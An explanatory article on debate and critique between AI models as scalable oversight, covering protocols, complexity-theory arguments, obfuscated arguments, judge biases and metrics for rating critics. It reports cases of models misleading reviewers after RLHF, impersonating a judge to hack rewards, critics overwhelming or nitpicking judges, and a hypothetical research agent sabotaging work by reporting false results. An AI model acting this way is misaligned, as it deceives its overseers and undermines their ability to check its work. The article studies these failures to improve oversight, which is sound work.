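# Debate and critique between AI models as a method of oversight, and anchoring on another model's answer

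## What does it mean for one AI model to check another, and why do it?

One AI model checks another by examining an answer, argument or piece of code the other model produced and reporting whether it is right. The report may go to a person or a third model, or it may be used in training to set the reward for the model that produced the work. This practice is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker human or model can supervise a more capable system. Methods range from a single written critique to a formal debate, in which two models argue and a judge decides.

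Some software companies already work this way. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows what people can review carefully. They built an AI reviewer at OpenAI that examines every proposed change to the company's code, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Programmers revised their code after 52.7% of its comments, so they found many of the comments worth acting on, but the figure doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

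### Judging work one could not have done

People can demonstrate some tasks and can recognise success in others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder cases, in which an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, even with an explanation attached. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the computer scientist Julian Michael asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

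Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes this problem worse. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Ratings measure approval, so if raters make systematic mistakes, the model can earn higher ratings by exploiting them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this with programs. They trained a small coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate a hurried reviewer. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Training barely improved the programs, yet the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs after training, up from 29.6% before. Many papers call such a wrong acceptance a false positive. Some faulty programs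 passed every test that the student wrote. The students had not reduced their effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another, so it was a fair substitute for their judgment, although one could object that basing it on two easy tests made the result likely.

Using a model as the judge removes the ten-minute limit but doesn't change the incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's approval as the reward. The trained model began to insert text that impersonated the judge, and received high rewards for wrong answers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task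 better.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton give practical reasons for using AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a companion post to the paper of the same title. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for a person to review quickly. Much of what people want from a model, such as code that others can maintain, also has no automatic test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of models to judge the training of the next, in which case the judge will usually be weaker than the model it judges.

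### One program, five arrangements

Three roles recur in this research under various names. The proposer is the model that gives the answer to be checked. The critic examines it and either reports faults or endorses it. The judge, a person or model that is usually weaker than the other two, gives the final verdict.

Suppose a developer asks a proposer for a function that detects clashes between meeting-room bookings. The function reports a clash if a new booking starts or ends during an existing one. If the room is taken from 10 to 11, it correctly rejects 9:30 to 10:30 and 10:30 to 11:30, and allows 12 to 1. But it also allows 9 to 12, which double-books the room, because neither 9 nor 12 falls between 10 and 11. This fault is easy to see once somebody points it out, but it would be hard to find in a few thousand lines of code.

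| Arrangement | Who acts, in what order | What the judge has at the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The proposer writes the program; the judge decides | Task and program |
| Consultancy | The proposer writes the program; one model argues for one verdict, with no opponent; the judge decides | Task, program and one side's case |
| Single critique | The proposer writes the program; a critic reads task and program and comments; the judge decides | Task, program and critique |
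| Assigned-side debate | The proposer writes the program; one debater must defend it and another must attack it; the judge decides | Task, program and both cases |
| Independent second opinion | The proposer writes the program; a reviewer who has seen no earlier discussion or verdict examines it; the judge weighs the report | Task, program and a report written without that history |

A judge working alone may try a few ordinary bookings, get the right results and accept the answer. Nothing prompts it to test a booking that completely contains another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats a judge working alone as the closest equivalent of a plain AI judge used in training.

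Consultancy adds a speaker. In open consultancy, which Elasky and colleagues used as their main baseline, the proposer defends the program it wrote, and would presumably list the bookings that work. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in a harsher form in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They picked one of two answers at random for the consultant to defend, so it argued for the wrong one half the time, and the judge questioned it between speeches. They meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a non-expert faces a single expert who may be dishonest. Debate can look better when compared with this version, because a consultant who must defend falsehoods can make the judge less accurate.

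A single critique is the shortest form of proposer-critic debate; longer forms let the proposer reply. A critic checking room-booking code may need only one line, such as a suggestion to book a room from 9 to 12 when it is already taken from 10 to 11. The judge can quickly run that case. The whole approach depends on problems being easier to verify than to find, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) stated for bugs in code in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

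It also matters whether the critic is allowed to agree with the answer. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic could endorse or reject the answer. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it more whenever the judge rejected a solution. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end.

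In assigned-side debate, the models don't choose what to argue. One must argue that the booking function works and the other that it fails, whatever either would have concluded by itself. If the function is faulty, the attacker has a real counterexample to find, but it must object even if the function is sound. Michael and colleagues applied this form to pairs of rival answers to reading questions. Their judge first stated how likely each answer seemed, the debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. Irving and colleagues had proposed a looser form in 2018, in which players choose their own answers and may give the same one, although in the experiment the researchers assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie.

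An independent second opinion, or cold review, comes from a reviewer that starts in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the program. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes several meanings of "independent". The reviewer may lack the original conversation, have no memory of earlier review rounds, hold a role that is not subordinate to the proposer's, or be a different model. The reviewer may also be shown the original request or not. Without it, a reviewer of the booking function would have to guess whether back-to-back meetings count as a clash.

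In the strictest version, the reviewer doesn't see the program either. It writes its own function from the task, and somebody runs both on the same bookings. If their results differ for 9 to 12, the comparison exposes the bug even though nobody suspected it, but it can't catch a mistake that both models made.

### Debate without a judge

"Debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, a quite different procedure with no separate judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own. The copies usually converged after a few rounds, and their common answer was the output. On arithmetic problems, three copies debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0%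 for a majority vote without debate.

In this procedure, three models would each write a version of the booking function, read one another's code and revise their own. No model is assigned to attack a particular version, and nobody outside the group decides the outcome. If two of the three share the bug, the third may correct them or copy them. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to better final answers. Findings about this procedure therefore transfer poorly to debate before a judge, where the models try to win a verdict and don't have to agree.

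### Anchoring and sycophancy

Reward hacking develops over the course of training. Two other failures can spoil a single review.

Anchoring occurs when something seen earlier pulls a judgement towards it more than its value as evidence warrants. A reviewer who reads the booking function first may adopt its framing of the problem, in terms of start and end times, and never think of a booking that encloses another. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a large effect of this kind on grade-school mathematics. A judge told to recompute the problem but shown a wrong answer accepted that answer 71.9% of the time. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the wrong answer was still visible.

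Sycophancy is agreeing with a user or another model because they have stated a view, rather than because of the reasons for it. In Quanta Magazine, Michael gives the example of a chatbot that apologises as soon as a user objects and concedes that two plus two is five. Sycophancy and anchoring can look identical from outside. A reviewer that endorses the faulty booking function may have absorbed the function's logic, or may have deferred to a proposer who sounded sure. Hiding the program helps with the first problem, and hiding the proposer's confidence helps with the second.

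### From pixels to training runs

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on images of handwritten digits rather than on language, with a judge that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the game favored the honest player much more than an argument in words would. Irving and colleagues based their case for expecting more from debate on an analogy with complexity theory.

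In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques pointing out flaws in summaries. People who had these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), critic models caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs in code than human contractors did. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist, but contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than critics working alone.

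Early results for debate in ordinary language were more mixed. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges who could not read the story under discussion reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancy. The speakers were people, many of them from a university debate team. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

Two accounts of the work that followed in 2024 seem to conflict. Quanta Magazine reported that debate always increased accuracy in a Google DeepMind study across many tasks, whereas *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reported no positive results from the same group on tasks without a hidden text. The accounts probably differ because they compare debate with different baselines. Debate did better than consultancy, but a later literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models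 Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported that it did not consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question.

The debates described so far were meant to help the judge. The 2018 proposal was about training, which researchers seriously pursued only later. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early attempt, in which the debaters were assigned sides. In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic before a weaker judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic, and the proposer's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. To get these results, the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques, because without a cap the critic soon won almost every time by overwhelming the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that once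 training ends, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

Two months later, Carro and colleagues reported that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly had no comparable gain and sometimes did worse.

The same general method has exposed real errors, failed to help judges, and rewarded critics for bluster. If a critic complains of "poor handling of edge cases" in every booking function, the judge can't use the complaint to tell which functions are wrong, even when it happens to be true. Naming the booking from 9 to 12 gives the judge a fact to check. When does criticism add information about whether the answer is right?

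## Why would debate be expected to favour the truth?

The theoretical case for debate starts from the idea that a false claim has a flaw an opponent can find. In 2018, Irving and colleagues designed a game that rewards the opponent for finding it. The players state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so a model that notices its opponent's mistake has an incentive to point it out.

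"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can assess both once a debater raises them. The debate ends when a debater has no reply left that could change the judge's mind.

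Most of the relevant considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February, never come up. A complete case would be a huge tree of points and replies, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each will choose the most damaging reply available. Similarly, a novice watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. To keep a debate on one path, the judge must let a debater win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points still stand, which may feel unnatural.

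The case for debate depends on the premise that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the premise holds, each player does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and a model might learn to do so by playing against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues treated it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

### Narrowing a dispute to one line

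Suppose the company from the room-booking example wants to know how many hours people used its meeting room over eight days. The true total is 36. The proposer's answer is 38, because it counted four hours on day 6 instead of two. The judge will only do simple addition and look up one day's log. The rules require the proposer to split its total into two parts, and the critic to identify which part is wrong.

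| Round | Claim in dispute | How the proposer splits it | What the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days 1–8: 38 hours | Days 1–4: 18; days 5–8: 20 | Days 5–8 |
| 2 | Days 5–8: 20 hours | Days 5–6: 11; days 7–8: 9 | Days 5–6 |
| 3 | Days 5–6: 11 hours | Day 5: 7; day 6: 4 | Day 6 |

The judge opens the log for day 6, finds two hours and rules for the critic. The proposer could have moved the two extra hours to another day, but it couldn't have removed them, because the parts must add up to the total it announced. If it had given 36 and split that total correctly, the log would have matched its figure for whichever day the critic disputed.

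Each round halves the range in dispute, so a debate over a log covering a million days would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still look up only one day. Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge adds and subtracts counts as the range shrinks, then tests whether a single number is prime.

The last step of a debate has to be something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, they guarded against this by telling the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the proposer might have invented the theorem.

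### What perfect players could settle

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, and it can measure how much debate could add. In this analysis, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model may give it one argument to check, it can settle the questions in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly. A completed sudoku grid is such a proof, since it may be hard to find but is easy to check.

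With a single argument, the answer to a question q is yes if there is some argument x that the judge accepts. If an opponent can reply, the answer is yes only if there is an x that the judge accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where H is the judge's verdict. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. PSPACE problems include working out which player wins from a given Go position when the game has a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical system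 for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of its state stays reasonably small.

Debate uses two models because one may not be enough when the task depends on human judgement. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can verify anything in PSPACE by questioning a single all-powerful, untrusted prover. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result needs a precise mathematical definition of the task. Human judgement is a black box. A model can learn or predict what people would say about a case, but nobody can write out the rule they follow. Shamir's theorem fails when a computation can consult a black box, but two competing provers can still make efficient checking possible.

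The PSPACE result assumes players with unlimited computing power and a judge that applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and didn't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the booking example, the critic knew which half was wrong because it could add up the hours itself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a dispute in which the critic can't locate the error. The proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test convinces the critic that the number has factors. The proposer then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to find a factor to say which. The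 security of RSA encryption depends on this being hard.

The critic can only guess where the flaw is. If an argument has a single flaw and each of 20 rounds splits the argument in two, random guesses will reach the flaw in about one debate in a million.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The factoring case is rather artificial, since an honest critic could defend the primality test instead of attacking the ranges. Barnes and Christiano were more concerned by their experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which every step looked plausible, and the honest debater couldn't find the bad step despite being sure that the conclusion was false.

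The honest side can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge learns no more from this objection than from the criticism "poor handling of edge cases" of the booking functions. Lying is then easier than refuting a lie, which reverses the premise of the 2018 proposal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that training would tend to produce arguments with such hard-to-locate flaws in some settings, because they arose without prompting in the experiments with people.

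### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy, from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is to make the proposer write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check, so that it cannot hide the flaw. The critic points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. An honest critic can find the flaw by working through the text, so its effort stays polynomial even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The name "doubly-efficient debate" refers to these limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

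That result treats human judgement as fixed, but people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version that uses probabilities. In their example, the proposer is a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study, estimating that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study. The proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and the critic wins otherwise.

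This version also assumes a Lipschitz condition, which means that if the probabilities of the individual judgements shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K points. Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, so the method saves a lot of work when K is small, but little or none when a conclusion is sensitive to small shifts in thousands of separate judgements.

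The main drawback is the amount of writing required. For a large change to a program, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument a person could check may be far too long for the model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning was short. In the booking dispute, the debaters avoided this problem by expanding only the part under challenge, but this selective expansion makes obfuscation possible.

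### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, still expands the argument selectively. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, now called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The proposer then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

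Suppose a dishonest proposer offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The proposer's reward depends on the size of the error, so obfuscation earns it very little. If nobody can find the flaw, the estimator wins, whereas in the older protocol the critic lost.

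The estimator could also lie by giving true subclaims low probabilities. To catch this, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its later estimates for the claim's parts, and rewards the proposer for predicting the direction of any mismatch. In the final round, human judgement replaces the estimator's figures. An estimator that lies must therefore contradict either itself or, at the end, the human. The rewards grow each round, so the proposer's gain from such a contradiction outweighs its earlier losses.

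Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- An honest proposer can expect a positive reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.
- Against any dishonest proposer, there is an estimator that does only moderately more computation and keeps the proposer's average reward low.

An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the claim has at most a 4% chance, no matter how many studies there are. By contrast, a proof with 100 indispensable steps has ρ = 100. The booking total is similarly unstable, because an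 error about any single day changes it.

The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. This is a safe way to fail, but it could rule out much of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof-checking program such as Lean verify mathematical subclaims, which would leave debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

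In the second guarantee, the bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, and ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge nobody could run in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one by other means. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that small language models trained on this game didn't settle into the predicted behaviour.

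The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error before the revision of July 2026. Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presented another protocol and proved it "instance optimal", meaning roughly that no protocol can do substantially better on any particular problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. If so, further progress depends partly on finding out what structure those judgements have.

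### How much the judge must read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does. They prove that if debate can settle a problem efficiently, this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length.

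Their method resembles the booking dispute, but without the rounds. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the critic gives the address of a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the address, the result at that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with a figure of about 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That figure is best read as a minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit. Under their formula, a calculation with a trillion steps would take 43 queries, but 40 of the bits read only show where to look, so the judge's work amounts to one small check.

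This efficiency depends on a critic that can always point the judge to the right place. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address the obfuscation problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic figure holds for debaters with realistic computing power, or for debates between actual language models.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These theorems mostly treat human judgement as the standard of truth. The 2023 paper allows for people disagreeing at random, but does not cover what happens if they are consistently wrong about some questions.

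Systematic mistakes do far more damage than random ones, because a debater can exploit them. Suppose a judge misreads one log entry in a hundred. If the misreadings are random, the honest side loses about one debate in a hundred. But if the judge always misreads entries for the same type of booking, a proposer that knows this can put its false hours there every time. Halving the dispute then leads the judge to an entry it will misread.

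Irving and colleagues saw a version of this danger in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater might open with a falsehood the judge already accepts. They argued that debate would work if judges were above some threshold of ability, but didn't know whether people were above it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. In its experiment, judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of the 196 cases where they explained their verdicts in writing.

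In theoretical work summarised by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose juries of varied judges as a defence. Variety helps because a majority vote can correct mistakes that the judges don't share. If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently, the majority errs 10.4% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, it errs as often as one judge would. Carro and colleagues found that when most of a panel of identical AI models held the same mistaken belief, majority voting preserved the mistake and adding more judges didn't help.

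*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the checker's mistakes in its theory, though it covers one model answering a person's questions, not a debate. The person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. If that chance is one-half and the person makes no mistakes, a false claim survives five checks about 3% of the time. But if the person wrongly rejects a true claim on one check in twenty, a true claim survives all five only 77% of the time. Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The guarantee also requires a limit on how often each check passes a false claim, and for many everyday judgements nobody knows that limit.

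A judge who rules correctly may still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate protocol can produce the right verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys. A debater could choose and frame true evidence to influence how the judge interprets it.

### What experiments would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what it would take to rely on all this in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, and the case rests on four claims:

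1. **The agent has become good at the debate game.** The theorems describe players at or near their best strategies, so experiments must show that training gets there and doesn't settle on something worse.
2. **An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.** This needs judges without blind spots that a debater can exploit. It also needs evidence that real research questions allow arguments of the kind the theorems cover, such as stable ones whose parts the debaters can answer.
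3. **The agent won't become much less honest once in use.** Buhl and colleagues propose to continue the training during deployment, since the agent will meet tasks unlike those it trained on.
4. **The setting can tolerate some errors.** Prover-estimator debate limits how often the proposer is wrong on average, but any single answer may still be false. A use in which one false answer could cause irreversible harm would need other protection.

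Mathematics can support part of the second claim by showing that honesty wins under stated conditions. Experiments are needed to establish whether those conditions hold for real models, judges and research tasks.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for borrowing the safety case from safety-critical industries but using it differently. Engineers in those industries maintain a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have tended to write one to justify a system that developers have already built. On that view, tests of the four claims should start early enough for a bad result to change how developers train the agent.

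## How can real criticism be told from a show of criticism?

The swap test checks whether a critic's remarks depend on the answer under review. In separate sessions, the critic reviews the faulty booking function, which allows a booking from 9 to 12 when the room is taken from 10 to 11, and a corrected copy that differs only in rejecting such bookings. If the critic names the problem in the faulty copy and not in the corrected one, its criticism is informative. If it complains of "poor handling of edge cases" both times, or approves both copies, its critique is empty because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

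Comparing a model's reviews of one pair of code samples proves little, because its reviews would usually differ somewhat even if the code were identical. A proper test needs many pairs, plus some whose differences shouldn't affect the review.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had a language model edit nearly 150 AI papers so that each paper's evidence no longer supported its claims, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. As a control, other edits changed only features like spelling and layout. They then compared automatic reviews of the original and edited papers by overall score, share of positive remarks and number of comments on soundness. The flaws had no significant effect on any of these measures.

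A review could mention a flaw in one line and otherwise stay the same, so *ProReviewer* (2026) checked whether reviews of 115 of these flawed papers mentioned the error. The best system listed the error among the paper's weaknesses 27% of the time. In some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

The best recent AI reviewers do much better on more concrete errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, such as swapped digits, flipped signs and misquoted sources, in 30 new papers. The top reviewer caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. But three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt caught 12%, 37% and 61% of the astrophysics errors.

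One reviewer, a coding agent, could download the cited papers and was instructed to verify claims about them, but it never opened one. It caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while a system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47%.

### Approving everything and objecting to everything

A critic can fail the swap test by approving both versions or by objecting to both. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a reviewer that approved almost everything. One model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right, and other models then reviewed its solutions. The weakest reviewer, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, wrote fluent, hedged reviews and rejected only two solutions. Both solutions were wrong, but neither rejection led to a correction, and the reviews doubled the cost.

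*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports the opposite failure. It paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks. In one collection, GPT-4o, now an old model, rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault. With the longer prompt, it caught four more buggy programs but wrongly rejected 77 more correct ones.

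Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that five models gave for 4,190 false objections. Almost half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. One remedy they propose is to run both the original program and the critic's "fixed" version on tests. If the original passes, the objection has little support.

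The longer prompt pushed GPT-4o toward finding problems, since a critic that approves has nothing to explain or fix. Training can also teach a critic to nitpick.

### A hundred answers, thirty of them wrong

Suppose three critics each examine the same 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. The first objects to none of the answers, and the second objects to all of them. The third, which is useful, objects to 21 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones.

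| Critic | Wrong answers it objects to | Right answers it objects to | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% | undefined | 0% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Objector | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Useful critic | 21 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 84% | 75% | 70% | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The other measures work as follows:

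- **Precision** is the share of objections that are right. The useful critic makes 28 objections and 21 are right, which gives 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of wrong answers that the critic objects to, here 21 out of 30, or 70%.
- **Macro-F1** first combines precision and recall into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.72 for the useful critic's objections. It then does the same for approvals. The useful critic approves 72 answers, of which 63 are right, and there are 70 right answers in all, so this F1 is 0.89. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.81. (The approver makes no objections, so its F1 for objections counts as zero.)
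- **Youden's J** is recall minus the share of right answers that the critic objects to. For the useful critic this is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

Youden's J expresses the swap test as a number. It is zero whenever a critic objects to right and wrong answers at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Macro-F1 lacks this property. A critic that objected to 30 answers at random would pick about 9 wrong ones and 21 right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.50. That is higher than the approver's score, although neither critic's verdicts depend on the answers.

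On the same figures, a judge starts with a 30% chance that any given answer is wrong. An objection from the useful critic raises this to 75%, and an approval lowers it to 12.5%. Verdicts from the approver and the objector leave it at 30%.

Accuracy can hide this difference. If only 5 of the 100 answers were wrong, the approver, which never objects, would score 95%. The useful critic would score only about 89% if it caught errors and raised false objections at the same rates as before. When most answers are wrong, the objector's accuracy is misleadingly high instead.

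Precision also depends on how many answers are wrong. With 5 wrong answers, the useful critic's J would still be 0.60, but its precision would fall to about 27%, so most of its objections would be mistaken.

J has a weakness of its own, because reviewers with similar J values can differ widely in precision. In Tanveer's results, the model that solved the problems rejected 41 of the 48 wrong solutions and 18 of the 52 right ones when it reviewed its own work. A model from another developer rejected 27 wrong solutions and only one right one. Their J values were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.54, but precision was 69% for self-review and 96% for the other model.

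After each rejection, the first model had one chance to revise. Its score rose from 52 to 58 with self-review, a gain small enough to be chance, and to 64 with the other reviewer. Self-review did limited harm because the model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false objections to right answers. In the other three cases, it switched to a wrong answer. When there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J gives a false objection to a right answer the same weight as a missed error, but in practice one may do much more harm than the other.

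A critic can also miss many flaws and still give real criticism. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, each with one sound request and one containing a faulty premise. The models spotted 49.5% of the faulty premises and wrongly criticised 0.6% of the sound requests, so J, the difference between the two rates, was 0.49. An objection from these models was therefore strong evidence of a faulty premise, but the lack of one was much weaker evidence that a request was sound.

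### Knowing which answers are wrong

All these measures require somebody to know which answers are wrong. Researchers find out in three main ways, and each leaves something out.

Researchers can test a critic by planting an error in a sound answer, because they then know exactly where the fault is. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and were told to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. These bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than natural bugs that reviewers had already caught. Neither set represents natural bugs that nobody has noticed.

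The "clean" original may contain faults too, so an objection to it isn't necessarily false. Zubeldia and colleagues had panels of models and calculation software examine such objections. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% were clearly false. But among objections to the mathematics, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are percentages of objections, not of clean papers, so they can't be used to calculate J.

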